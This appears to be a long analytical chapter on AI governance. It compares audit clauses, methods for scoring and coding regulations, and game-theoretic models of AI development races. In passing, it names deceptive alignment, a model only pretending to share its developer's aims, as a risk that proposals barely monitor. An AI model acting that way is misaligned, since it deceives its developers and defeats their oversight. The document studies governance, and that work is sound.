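The Joint Commitment and the Illinois Act both provide for an outside auditor, so they make a good test case. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), less than three months before the six companies signed the Joint Commitment.

Reports of the Joint Commitment differ on how binding its wording is. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that each firm agreed it "must establish" four layers of controls and audits. Infosecurity Magazine reports that companies "should" establish them. A scorer relying on the first report could easily mistake a recommendation for a duty.

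The clause scores 1 for obligation because the companies promise to follow it. "Should" alone would score 0, but The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the companies declare that they "are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it.

Under the audit clause, each company partners "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Partnering with an auditor is an identifiable act, but the clause doesn't define independence or set a date or frequency. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could hire a consultancy for a week in 2027 and plausibly claim to have met the commitment.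 The clause therefore scores 1 for precision.

Outside checking also scores 1. An outsider examines the company's controls, but the company picks the evaluator, the clause doesn't guarantee access to evidence, and the findings go to a committee of the company's board. If a company never hired an evaluator, the public might not find out.

The sanction score is 0. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism.

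The Illinois clause is far more detailed. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each large frontier developer "shall annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". Independence requires that neither party have a financial interest in the other and that payment not depend on the results. The report must include the auditor's methods, any material departures from the law, any conflicts of interest among the people involved, and the lead auditor's signature.

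The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If the developer does not have the audit done, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty.

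| | Joint Commitment, external auditor | Illinois, independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 1 | 2 |
| Precision | 1 | 2 |
| Outside checking | 1 | 2 |
| Sanction | 0 | 2 |

The Illinois audit requirement is both concrete and enforceable, and the Joint Commitment's is neither. Two of the Illinois scores are debatable, however. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices, but auditing frontier AI is so new that it is unclear which standards those are, and the clause does not name a body to write them. A strict scorer might therefore give precision a 1. Officials also see only a redacted report, even when they request access, so the 2 for outside checking depends heavily on the auditor.

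The two audits also examine slightly different things. The Illinois auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. Under the Joint Commitment, the evaluator would directly assess whether the safeguards work, which is arguably closer to what the public wants to know.

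But "as intended" presumably means as the company intended, and a developer in Illinois writes its own framework. Both audits therefore mostly check whether a company followed its own plans. A developer with a weak plan could pass either audit by following it.

### "Reasonable" and "appropriate"

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, and they use "rule" differently from Crawford and Ostrom. To a lawyer, a rule settles in advance what people must do, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to judge the conduct afterwards. (This has nothing to do with technical standards like ISO/IEC 42001.)

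Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" usually indicate a standard, but they may weaken only part of a clause. The Illinois General Assembly, like California's legislators, requires companies to review their safety frameworks yearly and update them "as appropriate". An outsider with access to a company's records could tell whether a year had passed without a review. But whether an update was appropriate is a matter of opinion, so the duty to update scores 1 for precision.

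In the audit clause, by contrast, "reasonably necessary" affects only which documents the auditor sees. The developer must still have an audit every year, however "reasonably" is interpreted.

A standard can also close a loophole that an exact rule would leave open. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has happened. A company therefore can't avoid the duty by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion from those facts. If the 72 hours ran from the company's formal confirmation of the incident, the starting point would be easier to date, but the company could delay the deadline by delaying its confirmation.

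The drawback is that someone has to decide what was reasonable. Courts normally do this case by case, and companies learn from the results. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Illinois Act, so there may be few cases to learn from.

### Exact duties that miss the risk

A requirement can get the highest score on all four dimensions and still do little for safety. Before releasing a new frontier model in Illinois, a developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Anyone can check this list in a few minutes, and a large developer that leaves something out can face a penalty. But a developer could publish all of this information accurately and still release a model that helps people build biological weapons.

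The list has some value, since regulators and users need to know what a product is and whom to contact. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. This duty matters much more for safety but is less exact, because developers assess the risk under frameworks they wrote themselves.

Legislators probably tend to be more exact about dates, addresses and documents than about how dangerous a model is, because scientists disagree about how to measure that danger. Someone who looked only for high-scoring requirements would therefore find many duties to file paperwork.

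The clause score can't correct for this because it doesn't measure how demanding a duty is. The analyst has to ask separately what could still go wrong if the developer complied perfectly, which for the Illinois list is almost everything.

### Wide exceptions

In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, exceptions belong to the conditions, and they may appear far from the duty they limit. Illinois forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The next paragraph of the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, which is sensible when the science is uncertain, but the Attorney General may have to argue about what executives believed as well as whether they were right.

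The Act also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could try to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, but the redaction must be necessary, and the developer must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The auditor can also read the unredacted version.

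An exception lowers the precision score if its limits are unclear, and it lowers the checking score if the developer alone decides when it applies and no outsider can review the decision. The redaction clause avoids the second problem for large developers because they must hire an auditor, who can review their redactions. Smaller frontier developers can also redact their documents, but they don't have to hire an auditor.

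Some provisions that look like exceptions still bind the developers that use them. Illinois will let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated. The federal text must require substantially equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports. A developer that chooses this route and then falls short has violated the Illinois Act, so nonbinding federal guidance could become binding on a developer that opts into it.

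### Rules and standards when the technology changes

Exact rules are predictable and easy to check, but they go out of date. A statute that listed the AI capabilities considered dangerous in 2023 would miss some that matter now. A broad duty to manage catastrophic risk covers new dangers without an amendment.

This seems to favour standards for AI, though not necessarily soft law, which some people think it also supports. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that international actors often prefer arrangements with less precision, weaker obligations or less delegation. These are separate choices, so a legislature that wants flexibility can relax precision and keep the duty binding.

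A vague duty needs an active court or regulator to interpret it. Otherwise, the developer largely decides what it means. The Sherman Act works because courts have the authority to interpret it, and Abbott and colleagues describe how European courts and officials built a detailed body of law on the similarly vague competition articles of the Treaty of Rome.

Officials normally use secondary hard law, meaning regulations or agency rules made under a statute, to turn a broad duty into specific ones and revise them as the technology changes. AI governance has few such rules. They made up only 6 of the 101 instruments in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

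Courts are also slow. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and the Supreme Court didn't adopt the "rule of reason", its main test for applying the act, until 1911. A frontier model may be obsolete before a court decides whether its developer took appropriate precautions.

A duty probably works best with rules for the parts that don't depend on the technology and standards for the parts that do. Deadlines, the auditor's independence and the list of people who receive the report can be exact, because they will make as much sense in ten years as they do now. The choice of tests for a new model needs more room for judgement. Illinois divides its audit clause roughly this way, but it leaves the audit standards to a profession that has barely begun to write them.

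## How to compare whole proposals

To compare whole proposals, an analyst has to choose which ones to include, set the criteria, code each text against them, combine the codes and check the result. Each step can bias the comparison.

Franklin (2026) made one such comparison in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an April post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He scored 21 instruments against 29 subcategories of risk, for a total of 609 scores. He doesn't report a second scorer or any test of agreement between scorers, but he published the scores with the excerpts and reasoning behind them, so other people can rework his numbers.

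### Choosing the proposals

Franklin chose his instruments for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to frontier AI. They include the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Such declarations are prominent but contain few duties, so a sample with more statutes would probably have scored higher.

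An analyst who codes every document in an archive doesn't have to pick proposals by hand, but the sample then depends on the archive's rules for what to include and how to count it. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes the rules of an archive run from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AGORA generally leaves out laws that predate modern machine learning, even if they apply to AI. It excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but would include a regulation applying that act to racially discriminatory AI. The archive also splits very large statutes, such as the yearly US defence authorization acts, into separate entries, so one act of Congress can count several times.

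These rules can affect the findings. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 federal documents from AGORA with ratings by 272 experts. The experts thought finance and healthcare were highly vulnerable to AI risks, yet the documents covered both less than public administration or national security. But banks and hospitals already had to follow many general laws, which AGORA mostly excludes. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove either sector lacks protection. They also count bills alongside enacted laws, so their results measure how much federal documents cover a subject, not how much law exists.

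### Fixing the criteria

Franklin's criteria are risks, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2023 criteria were mostly types of requirement. A list of risks favours broad instruments, because an instrument written for one problem gets a 0 for nearly every other risk, however well it deals with that problem.

The number of criteria on each subject also acts as a hidden weight. If an analyst splits cyberattacks into five criteria and job losses into one, the total will mostly reflect cyberattacks. Franklin sorted his 29 subcategories into eight groups, and his overall average gives the larger groups more influence. The extra influence makes little difference in his case, since the plain average of the eight group averages is 0.63 and the average of all 609 scores is 0.64.

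Fixing the criteria before reading the texts makes it harder to favour a preferred proposal, but the criteria may miss something important. Franklin found that AI agents, which can act in the world without supervision, didn't fit neatly into any of his subcategories. He could reasonably add a subcategory for them, as long as he then rescored all 21 instruments.

### Coding the texts

Franklin used a scale from 0 to 3.

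| Score | What the instrument contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the risk |
| 1 | An acknowledgement in a preamble or a principle, but no operative provisions |
| 2 | Specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices |
| 3 | Specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies |

He scored only what each instrument mandates, not what it implies, so a lofty preamble earns no marks. But a score of 2 can mean either a legal duty or a recommended practice, so the scale separates binding texts from voluntary ones only at the top. Even there the separation is imperfect, because a company can set up its own oversight body.

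Hung and colleagues measured detail instead. They defined breadth as the share of documents that mention a subject, and depth as the share of those that reach "good coverage", which typically takes at least a paragraph of explicit governance measures. If 200 of the 684 documents mentioned a risk and 50 of those covered it well, breadth would be 29% and depth 25%. Reporting breadth and depth separately is useful, but a coder who relied too much on length could score a paragraph of weak procedures higher than a one-sentence ban.

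Coders also usually know who wrote a text, so someone who trusts Anthropic may read an ambiguous sentence in its policy as a requirement, while a sceptic reads it as a description. Recording the excerpt behind each score, as Franklin did, lets readers catch this but doesn't prevent it.

### Franklin's results

The average score was 0.64 out of 3. Franklin also reports a score for each instrument in each of the eight groups, 168 in all. Of these, 58% were 0, 30% were 1, 10% were 2 and 2% were 3, the only score that indicates enforcement.

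| Group of risks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and epistemic | 0.62 |
| Operational and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

Society doesn't need 21 instruments to address every risk, and a single good law might be enough for some, so the low average is less alarming than it looks. A risk that no instrument addresses is a better sign of a gap. Franklin found eleven subcategories with almost no coverage, including monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and protection against people losing skills that they leave to AI.

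Franklin thinks risks get more attention when institutions can already address them. Developers know how to run safety evaluations, but dealing with job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together. He also argues that company policies neglect risks the companies help cause, such as market concentration.

His numbers only partly support this second claim. Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, the same as the average for all 21 instruments, and Google DeepMind's framework scored 0.0. On governance and institutional risks, the group that includes market concentration, Anthropic scored 1.3 and DeepMind 1.0, both above the average of 0.85. Governments seem to neglect the economic risks about as much as Anthropic does.

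### Separating coverage from enforcement

In Franklin's most surprising result, Anthropic's voluntary policy scored higher than the EU's AI Act, by 2.3 to 1.3 on alignment and control and by 2.3 to 0.5 on security and conflict. DeepMind's framework matched Anthropic's policy. Franklin concludes that company policies are strong on technical safety but give the false impression that they cover more than that.

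The comparison is hard to interpret because a single score combines coverage and enforcement. Suppose a voluntary policy has detailed provisions on four risks and scores 2 on each, while a law has enforceable provisions on two of them, scoring 3 on each, and scores 0 on the two it ignores. The policy averages 2.0 and the law 1.5, even though only the law is binding.

Coverage and enforceability can go on separate axes. On the coverage axis, a 3 becomes a 2, because the extra point was for enforcement. The other axis shows whether a breach can bring a legal penalty. The published averages don't show exactly how many 3s each instrument got, but they do limit what its average coverage score could be. An original average of 2.3 implies average coverage between about 1.5, if every score was a 0 or a 3, and 2.0, the new maximum.

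| | Coverage of alignment and control (0–2) | Coverage of security and conflict (0–2) | Legal penalties in the instrument itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.5–2.0 | 1.5–2.0 | No |
| EU AI Act | 0.9–1.3 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |

Anthropic's policy still covers more, so Franklin's observation about coverage holds. But the Act has stronger enforcement, and which instrument is better overall depends on how much coverage the reader would give up for a legal penalty. The last column is approximate, because a law can attach penalties to only some of its provisions.

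An instrument can also become more or less enforceable without any change to its text. For example, a voluntary policy gains some legal force if a large developer publishes it as its framework under SB 53.

Franklin's figures for enforcement are less reliable than those for coverage. He writes that no company instrument scored 3 on any subcategory, but he also reports an average of 2.3, which is impossible without at least one 3. He calls 2.3 the highest score in the matrix, which is hard to reconcile with 2% of the group-level cells scoring 3. He may have counted a company's internal oversight as enforcement in some places but not others. His broader finding that enforcement is rare would probably still hold after a correction, but the exact figure of 2% is unreliable.

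### Combining the scores

The usual way to turn several scores into one is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a proposal's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. An ordinary average, like Franklin's, is a weighted sum with equal weights.

A weakest-link rule takes the lowest score instead:

M = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The two rules can disagree, as with these hypothetical proposals scored from 0 to 2.

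| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 2 | 1 |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 1 |
| Independent audit | 2 | 1 |
| Penalties | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum, equal weights** | **1.5** | **1.0** |
| **Weakest link** | **0** | **1** |

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, while the weakest-link rule doesn't. The better method depends on how developers behave. Proposal A gives the public more protection if developers would comply without the threat of a penalty, but its strict requirements might achieve very little if they would ignore any duty that cost them money.

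Changing the weights can also reverse the result. If the three other criteria share the remaining weight, A has the higher weighted sum unless penalties carry more than half of the total weight. A reader who cares mostly about penalties might well give them that much weight.

The weakest-link rule has problems too. It gives Proposal A the same score as a blank page. Adding criteria can also lower a proposal's score but never raise it, so long lists make every proposal look bad.

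Hung and colleagues chose a compromise, the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. They used it to combine how often documents on a given risk mention a sector with how deeply they cover that risk and sector together. Because a depth score of zero would make the combined score zero, they set the minimum depth score at 0.1. If 90% of the documents on a risk mentioned a sector but the depth score was only 0.1, the geometric mean would be 0.3. An ordinary average would give 0.5, and the weakest-link rule would give 0.1.

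Averaging scores on a scale like Franklin's also means assuming that each step is worth the same. That is hard to believe, because going from silence to a mention would then count as much as going from a provision to an enforceable one.

### Whether coders agree

If two people code the same texts and get different answers, the comparison partly reflects who did the coding. The simplest check is the share of items on which they agree, but coders who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

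κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder used each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' rules on generative AI, includes one question that was easy to code consistently and one that was hard. A second coder agreed with the original coding 88% of the time on whether the rules required disclosure of AI use (kappa = 0.824). They agreed on the overall classification, which had five categories, in only 43 of 75 cases (57.3%). Kappa was 0.395, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement.

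Most of the 32 disagreements were about how strict a rule was. In eleven cases, one coder saw a potential breach and the other saw a clear prohibition. In ten more, one thought the rules left the matter undetermined and the other thought they permitted the conduct under certain conditions. Anyone scoring AI laws for obligation or precision has to make similar judgements.

The study calls 0.395 "moderate" agreement, but it is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale used in *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), where "moderate" starts at 0.41. These labels are conventions, and there were few enough cases that the true figure could plausibly fall in either range.

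Kappa can also look poor when coders agree nearly all the time. Suppose two coders check 100 clauses for legal penalties. They agree that 94 have none and that two have them, and each coder finds a penalty in two clauses where the other finds none. They agree on 96% of the clauses, but because both say "none" so often, chance alone would produce about 92% agreement, and kappa is only 0.48. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which codes AI incidents and had this problem, recommends reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate. This advice matters for AI governance because enforcement is rare in most collections of proposals.

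For AGORA, Arnold and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. Two separate pairs of people coded 21 instruments for the presence of 77 themes. Agreement was 0.83 overall but ranged from 0.43 to 1 across the themes. Each pair had discussed its own disagreements before the comparison, which probably raised agreement above what two people working alone would reach. It is also easier to agree on whether a law mentions audits than on how strict its audit clause is.

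### Language models as coders

Language models can classify far more documents than people can. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot with the MIT AI Risk Initiative that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The researchers chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. Six documents is a small test for a collection that size, especially since laws, company policies and technical standards use different language.

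One of the pilot's main findings was that "governance failure" was among the risks that documents covered most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* has since warned that the model didn't identify this category reliably enough for the finding to be usable. Any document about AI governance describes institutions and procedures, but it covers governance failure only if it explains how they might fail. The Initiative found that the model tended to report coverage whenever a text contained governance-related language.

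Agreement between coders, human or machine, shows that they apply a category consistently, but not necessarily correctly. A model that makes the same mistake every time would look very reliable if someone ran it twice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its systematic validation study is still under way, and it treats the patterns in its map, which now covers more than 1,000 documents, as indicative. Hung and colleagues used the project's codes for their September 2026 paper, so the paper's results partly depend on the same model.

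### Sensitivity tests

A sensitivity test changes one choice in the method and repeats the comparison. If a small, reasonable change reverses the ranking, the ranking depends on that choice as much as on the proposals. In the 2023 scorecard, for instance, Chinese policy and the French revision of the EU's AI Act swapped places when only the binding criteria counted.

The same test works on single scores. Franklin's groups average three to four subcategories each, so moving one score by one level changes a group average by roughly 0.3. One such change could erase Anthropic's lead over DeepMind on governance and institutional risks. Erasing its lead over the AI Act on alignment and control would take three or four such changes, all in the same direction, so that lead is much less sensitive to individual scores.

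Analysts can also leave out a criterion or change a technical setting. Hung and colleagues repeated their calculations without one of their 24 risk categories, and again with a minimum depth of 0.05 instead of 0.1. In the example above, the lower minimum would reduce the sector's coverage from 0.3 to 0.21, but this matters only if the sectors change order.

Probably the most useful way to test a comparison of AI rules is to recode the doubtful clauses, first in a proposal's favour and then against it. If a proposal ranks third under one coding and ninth under the other, the analyst should publish that range instead of a single rank.

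### Classifying laws without scoring them

Some researchers avoid totals altogether. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes laws along eleven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Status | Whether the text has become law |
| Novelty | Whether it is a new AI law or adapts an existing one |
| Digital legal maturity | How developed the jurisdiction's other digital laws are |
| Reach | Whether it covers industry, government or individuals |
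| Enforcement | Reporting, third-party audits, responsible agencies, liability and supervised trials of new systems |
| Sanctions | Criminal charges, fines and orders to stop |
| Operationalization | Technical standards, auditing and expert staff |
| International cooperation | Alignment with agreements such as the OECD's AI Principles |
| Consultation | Whether civil society and companies took part |
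| Approach | Whether the rules apply before harm occurs or afterwards |
| Focus | Whether the rules target a technology or its uses |

The researchers applied the taxonomy to the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, Canada's AI and Data Act, China's interim rules on generative AI, and Brazil's Bill 2338/2023. They chose government texts that had binding requirements and global influence, and that differed in approach. They found that the American and Chinese texts mainly targeted technologies, while the other three began with particular uses of AI and later added rules for general-purpose systems.

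Scoring each dimension separately preserves information that a total would lose. Brazil's bill would earn a high score for sanctions because it would allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of a company's turnover. But it was not yet law when the taxonomy appeared in 2025, since only Brazil's Senate had approved it. By then Canada's bill had stalled and President Trump had revoked Biden's order, so two of the five texts were in force.

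The researchers tried to use only dimensions that they could measure with little discretion, and they met regularly to resolve differences. Some entries still conflict, which shows that a classification needs a check on its coding even when it uses no numbers. According to the row on third-party audits, the EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly mention them, but the row on auditing quotes the Act's requirement for periodic audits by "notified bodies", which are independent assessors. For Canada, one row quotes a power to order an independent audit, while another describes auditing as "not directly addressed".

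### Comparing assumptions

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, CSET, November 2025) examines what would have to be true for a proposal to work. It first breaks each proposal down by why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, then looks at how the answers fit together. A proposal that relies on auditors, for example, assumes that capable auditors exist and can get access to the systems.

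They applied the method to five American proposals:

- OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to frontier risk
- "Zero Trust AI Governance", by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups
- "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper by 24 scholars
- SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed
- a framework on extreme risks by four US senators

All five assumed that safety standards or risk-management frameworks are necessary, and that developers, users and government need to share information. Four assumed that government has the talent for technical work such as setting standards, and four assumed that a working system of third-party auditors exists. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether the audit system works, including problems with auditors' independence and poorly defined audit standards. If that research is right, four quite different proposals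 share the same weakness, and a scorecard that gave each a tick for audits would not show it.

There was much less agreement about which techniques work. Watermarking AI output, preventing the theft of models and monitoring who uses large amounts of computation each appeared in only two or three proposals. Only SB 1047 assumed that a developer can shut a model down completely.

The method suits a legislature that doesn't yet know which proposal it will adopt. The legislature could fund auditor training now, since most of the proposals would need auditors. But the method doesn't show which proposal is strictest, and Narayanan and colleagues deliberately don't judge the proposals' merits. They note that the senators' framework sets no consequences for violations, but this doesn't lower its standing in the analysis.

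The coding also involves judgement. OpenAI's document doesn't mention disclosing information to government, but Narayanan and colleagues counted it as assuming that disclosures are useful, because OpenAI planned to publish reports on its models and warn other developers about weaknesses. They also caution that a blank in their tables means only that a proposal doesn't address an assumption, not that its authors reject it. The comparison covers five proposals, all from the United States, so "most" can mean three documents.

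The proposals differed most over who should oversee frontier AI. Four gave government the main responsibility, while OpenAI's relied on the company's own teams and a few outside partners. Unlike the others, OpenAI's proposal therefore depends on the assumption that a company will keep restraining itself when its rivals might not.

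## Why competition is said to defeat voluntary guidelines

Economists and AI researchers have worked out in detail why competition might defeat voluntary guidelines, which the Future of Life Institute mostly took for granted. The argument has three premises:

1. Safety work takes time that a developer could have spent making its models more capable or releasing them sooner.
2. Rivals gain from that time, because customers, investors and skilled staff favour the company with the best model.
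3. Developers can't verify how careful their rivals are being.

A developer that holds back loses ground to rivals that don't, so it gradually becomes less cautious. Developers could all rush even if every one of them preferred a careful industry to a hasty one, because none of them controls what the others do.

The conclusion applies only to restraint that each developer chooses alone. Binding requirements are one remedy, but the reasoning does not rule out others, such as agreements between developers with penalties for breaking them.

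### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The table shows what one of them earns, in arbitrary units. The other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Developer is fast** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival is careful, going fast earns 4 instead of 3. If the rival is fast, going fast earns 2 instead of 1. Going fast is better by 1 either way, so game theorists say it "dominates" being careful. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both developers go fast and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 3 each by being careful.

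The third premise doesn't matter here, because a developer would still earn more by going fast even if it knew for certain that its rival was careful. Verification only helps if somebody can respond to the findings.

A regulator could respond with a fine for going fast. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the size of the fine, and once it exceeds 1, being careful is the better choice whatever competitors do. A fine of 5 with a 10% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 0.5, which is too low to change the choice. Raising the chance to 30% gives 1.5, which is enough. If either the chance of detection or the fine is zero, the expected penalty is zero, so an enforceable requirement needs both outside checking and a sanction.

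The payoffs might also be different from the start. Suppose a lone fast developer earns only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Developer is fast** | 2 | 2 |

Now each developer does best when both are careful, and neither gains by departing from that. But if each expects the other to rush, neither gains by being careful alone, so it is also stable for both to rush. A developer does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. Trust can then sustain restraint without fines, and a public pledge helps by giving each side a reason to trust the other.

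Much of the dispute about voluntary guidelines is over which table is closer to the truth, and the answer probably depends on the measure. Publishing a safety framework takes a developer almost no time, so developers may well keep a pledge to publish one. A pledge to delay a finished model for six months is much more like the first game.

### The number of rivals and what they know

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. They assume the first true AI will be so powerful that only the winning team's precautions matter. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

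A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In their first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, so the cut also adds ε/n to its risk of disaster. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) rises.

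They also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

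In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the model's parameter values. When enmity is below 1 and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capability is less dangerous than knowing only one's own.

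Extra teams usually add danger, but they reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

The model uses no data, so all of this follows from its assumptions. It also has no customers, courts or regulators, and the teams choose only once, so they can't punish a rival that cuts corners.

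### When restraint can last

Real developers release models year after year and can react to each other. Suppose the two developers play the first game repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast forever. A developer that goes fast first earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, while staying careful earns 3 every round. If a developer values each round at least half as much as the one before it, staying careful is better.

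This depends on noticing the cheating quickly. If the others take two rounds to notice, the cheater earns 4 twice, and restraint lasts only if a developer values each round at least 71% as much as the one before. So the third premise does matter once developers can respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a richer version in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed. If the leading firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

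The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with two cutoffs. Below the lower one, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above the upper one, permanent racing isn't stable, because a leader would gain by slowing briefly even against a rival that never slowed. Between them, racing and pacing are both stable, much like in the second game above. In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9, so the firms could end up either way. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing, so it races.

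Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs and so favours restraint. Secrecy works against restraint, because a firm that can develop a model internally for a long time without its rival seeing it can build a lead before the rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing becomes impossible if the rival's view of the model is delayed long enough.

This result is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, although it seems to contradict it. In a single contest, a team that knows a rival's capability can use that knowledge only to decide whether a shortcut is worth taking. In a continuing contest, the team can also respond if the rival speeds up, and the rival knows this. The continuing contest seems closer to today's industry, so the case for making developers disclose their internal progress is probably stronger than the 2013 model suggests.

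Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, argued less formally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could make companies underinvest in safety. They identified five factors that help companies cooperate anyway, each of which corresponds to a change in the two-developer game.

| Factor | What it changes in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Raises a developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful |
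| Shared upside | Raises the 3 that each earns when both are careful |
| Low exposure | Raises the 1 that a careful developer earns against a fast one |
| Low advantage | Lowers the 4 that a lone fast developer earns |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 2 that each earns when both are fast |

Their suggestions include joint research on safety problems, more outside oversight, and correcting misconceptions about AI development. Correcting misconceptions matters because companies that wrongly believe they are in a desperate race may start one.

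Askell and colleagues also questioned the second premise. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. If that is true of AI, companies gain less from speed and the argument is weaker. They didn't predict which advantage would be larger, and described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

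### Pledges with penalties

The Anh Han and his colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents their baseline model. Safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones give up nothing and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

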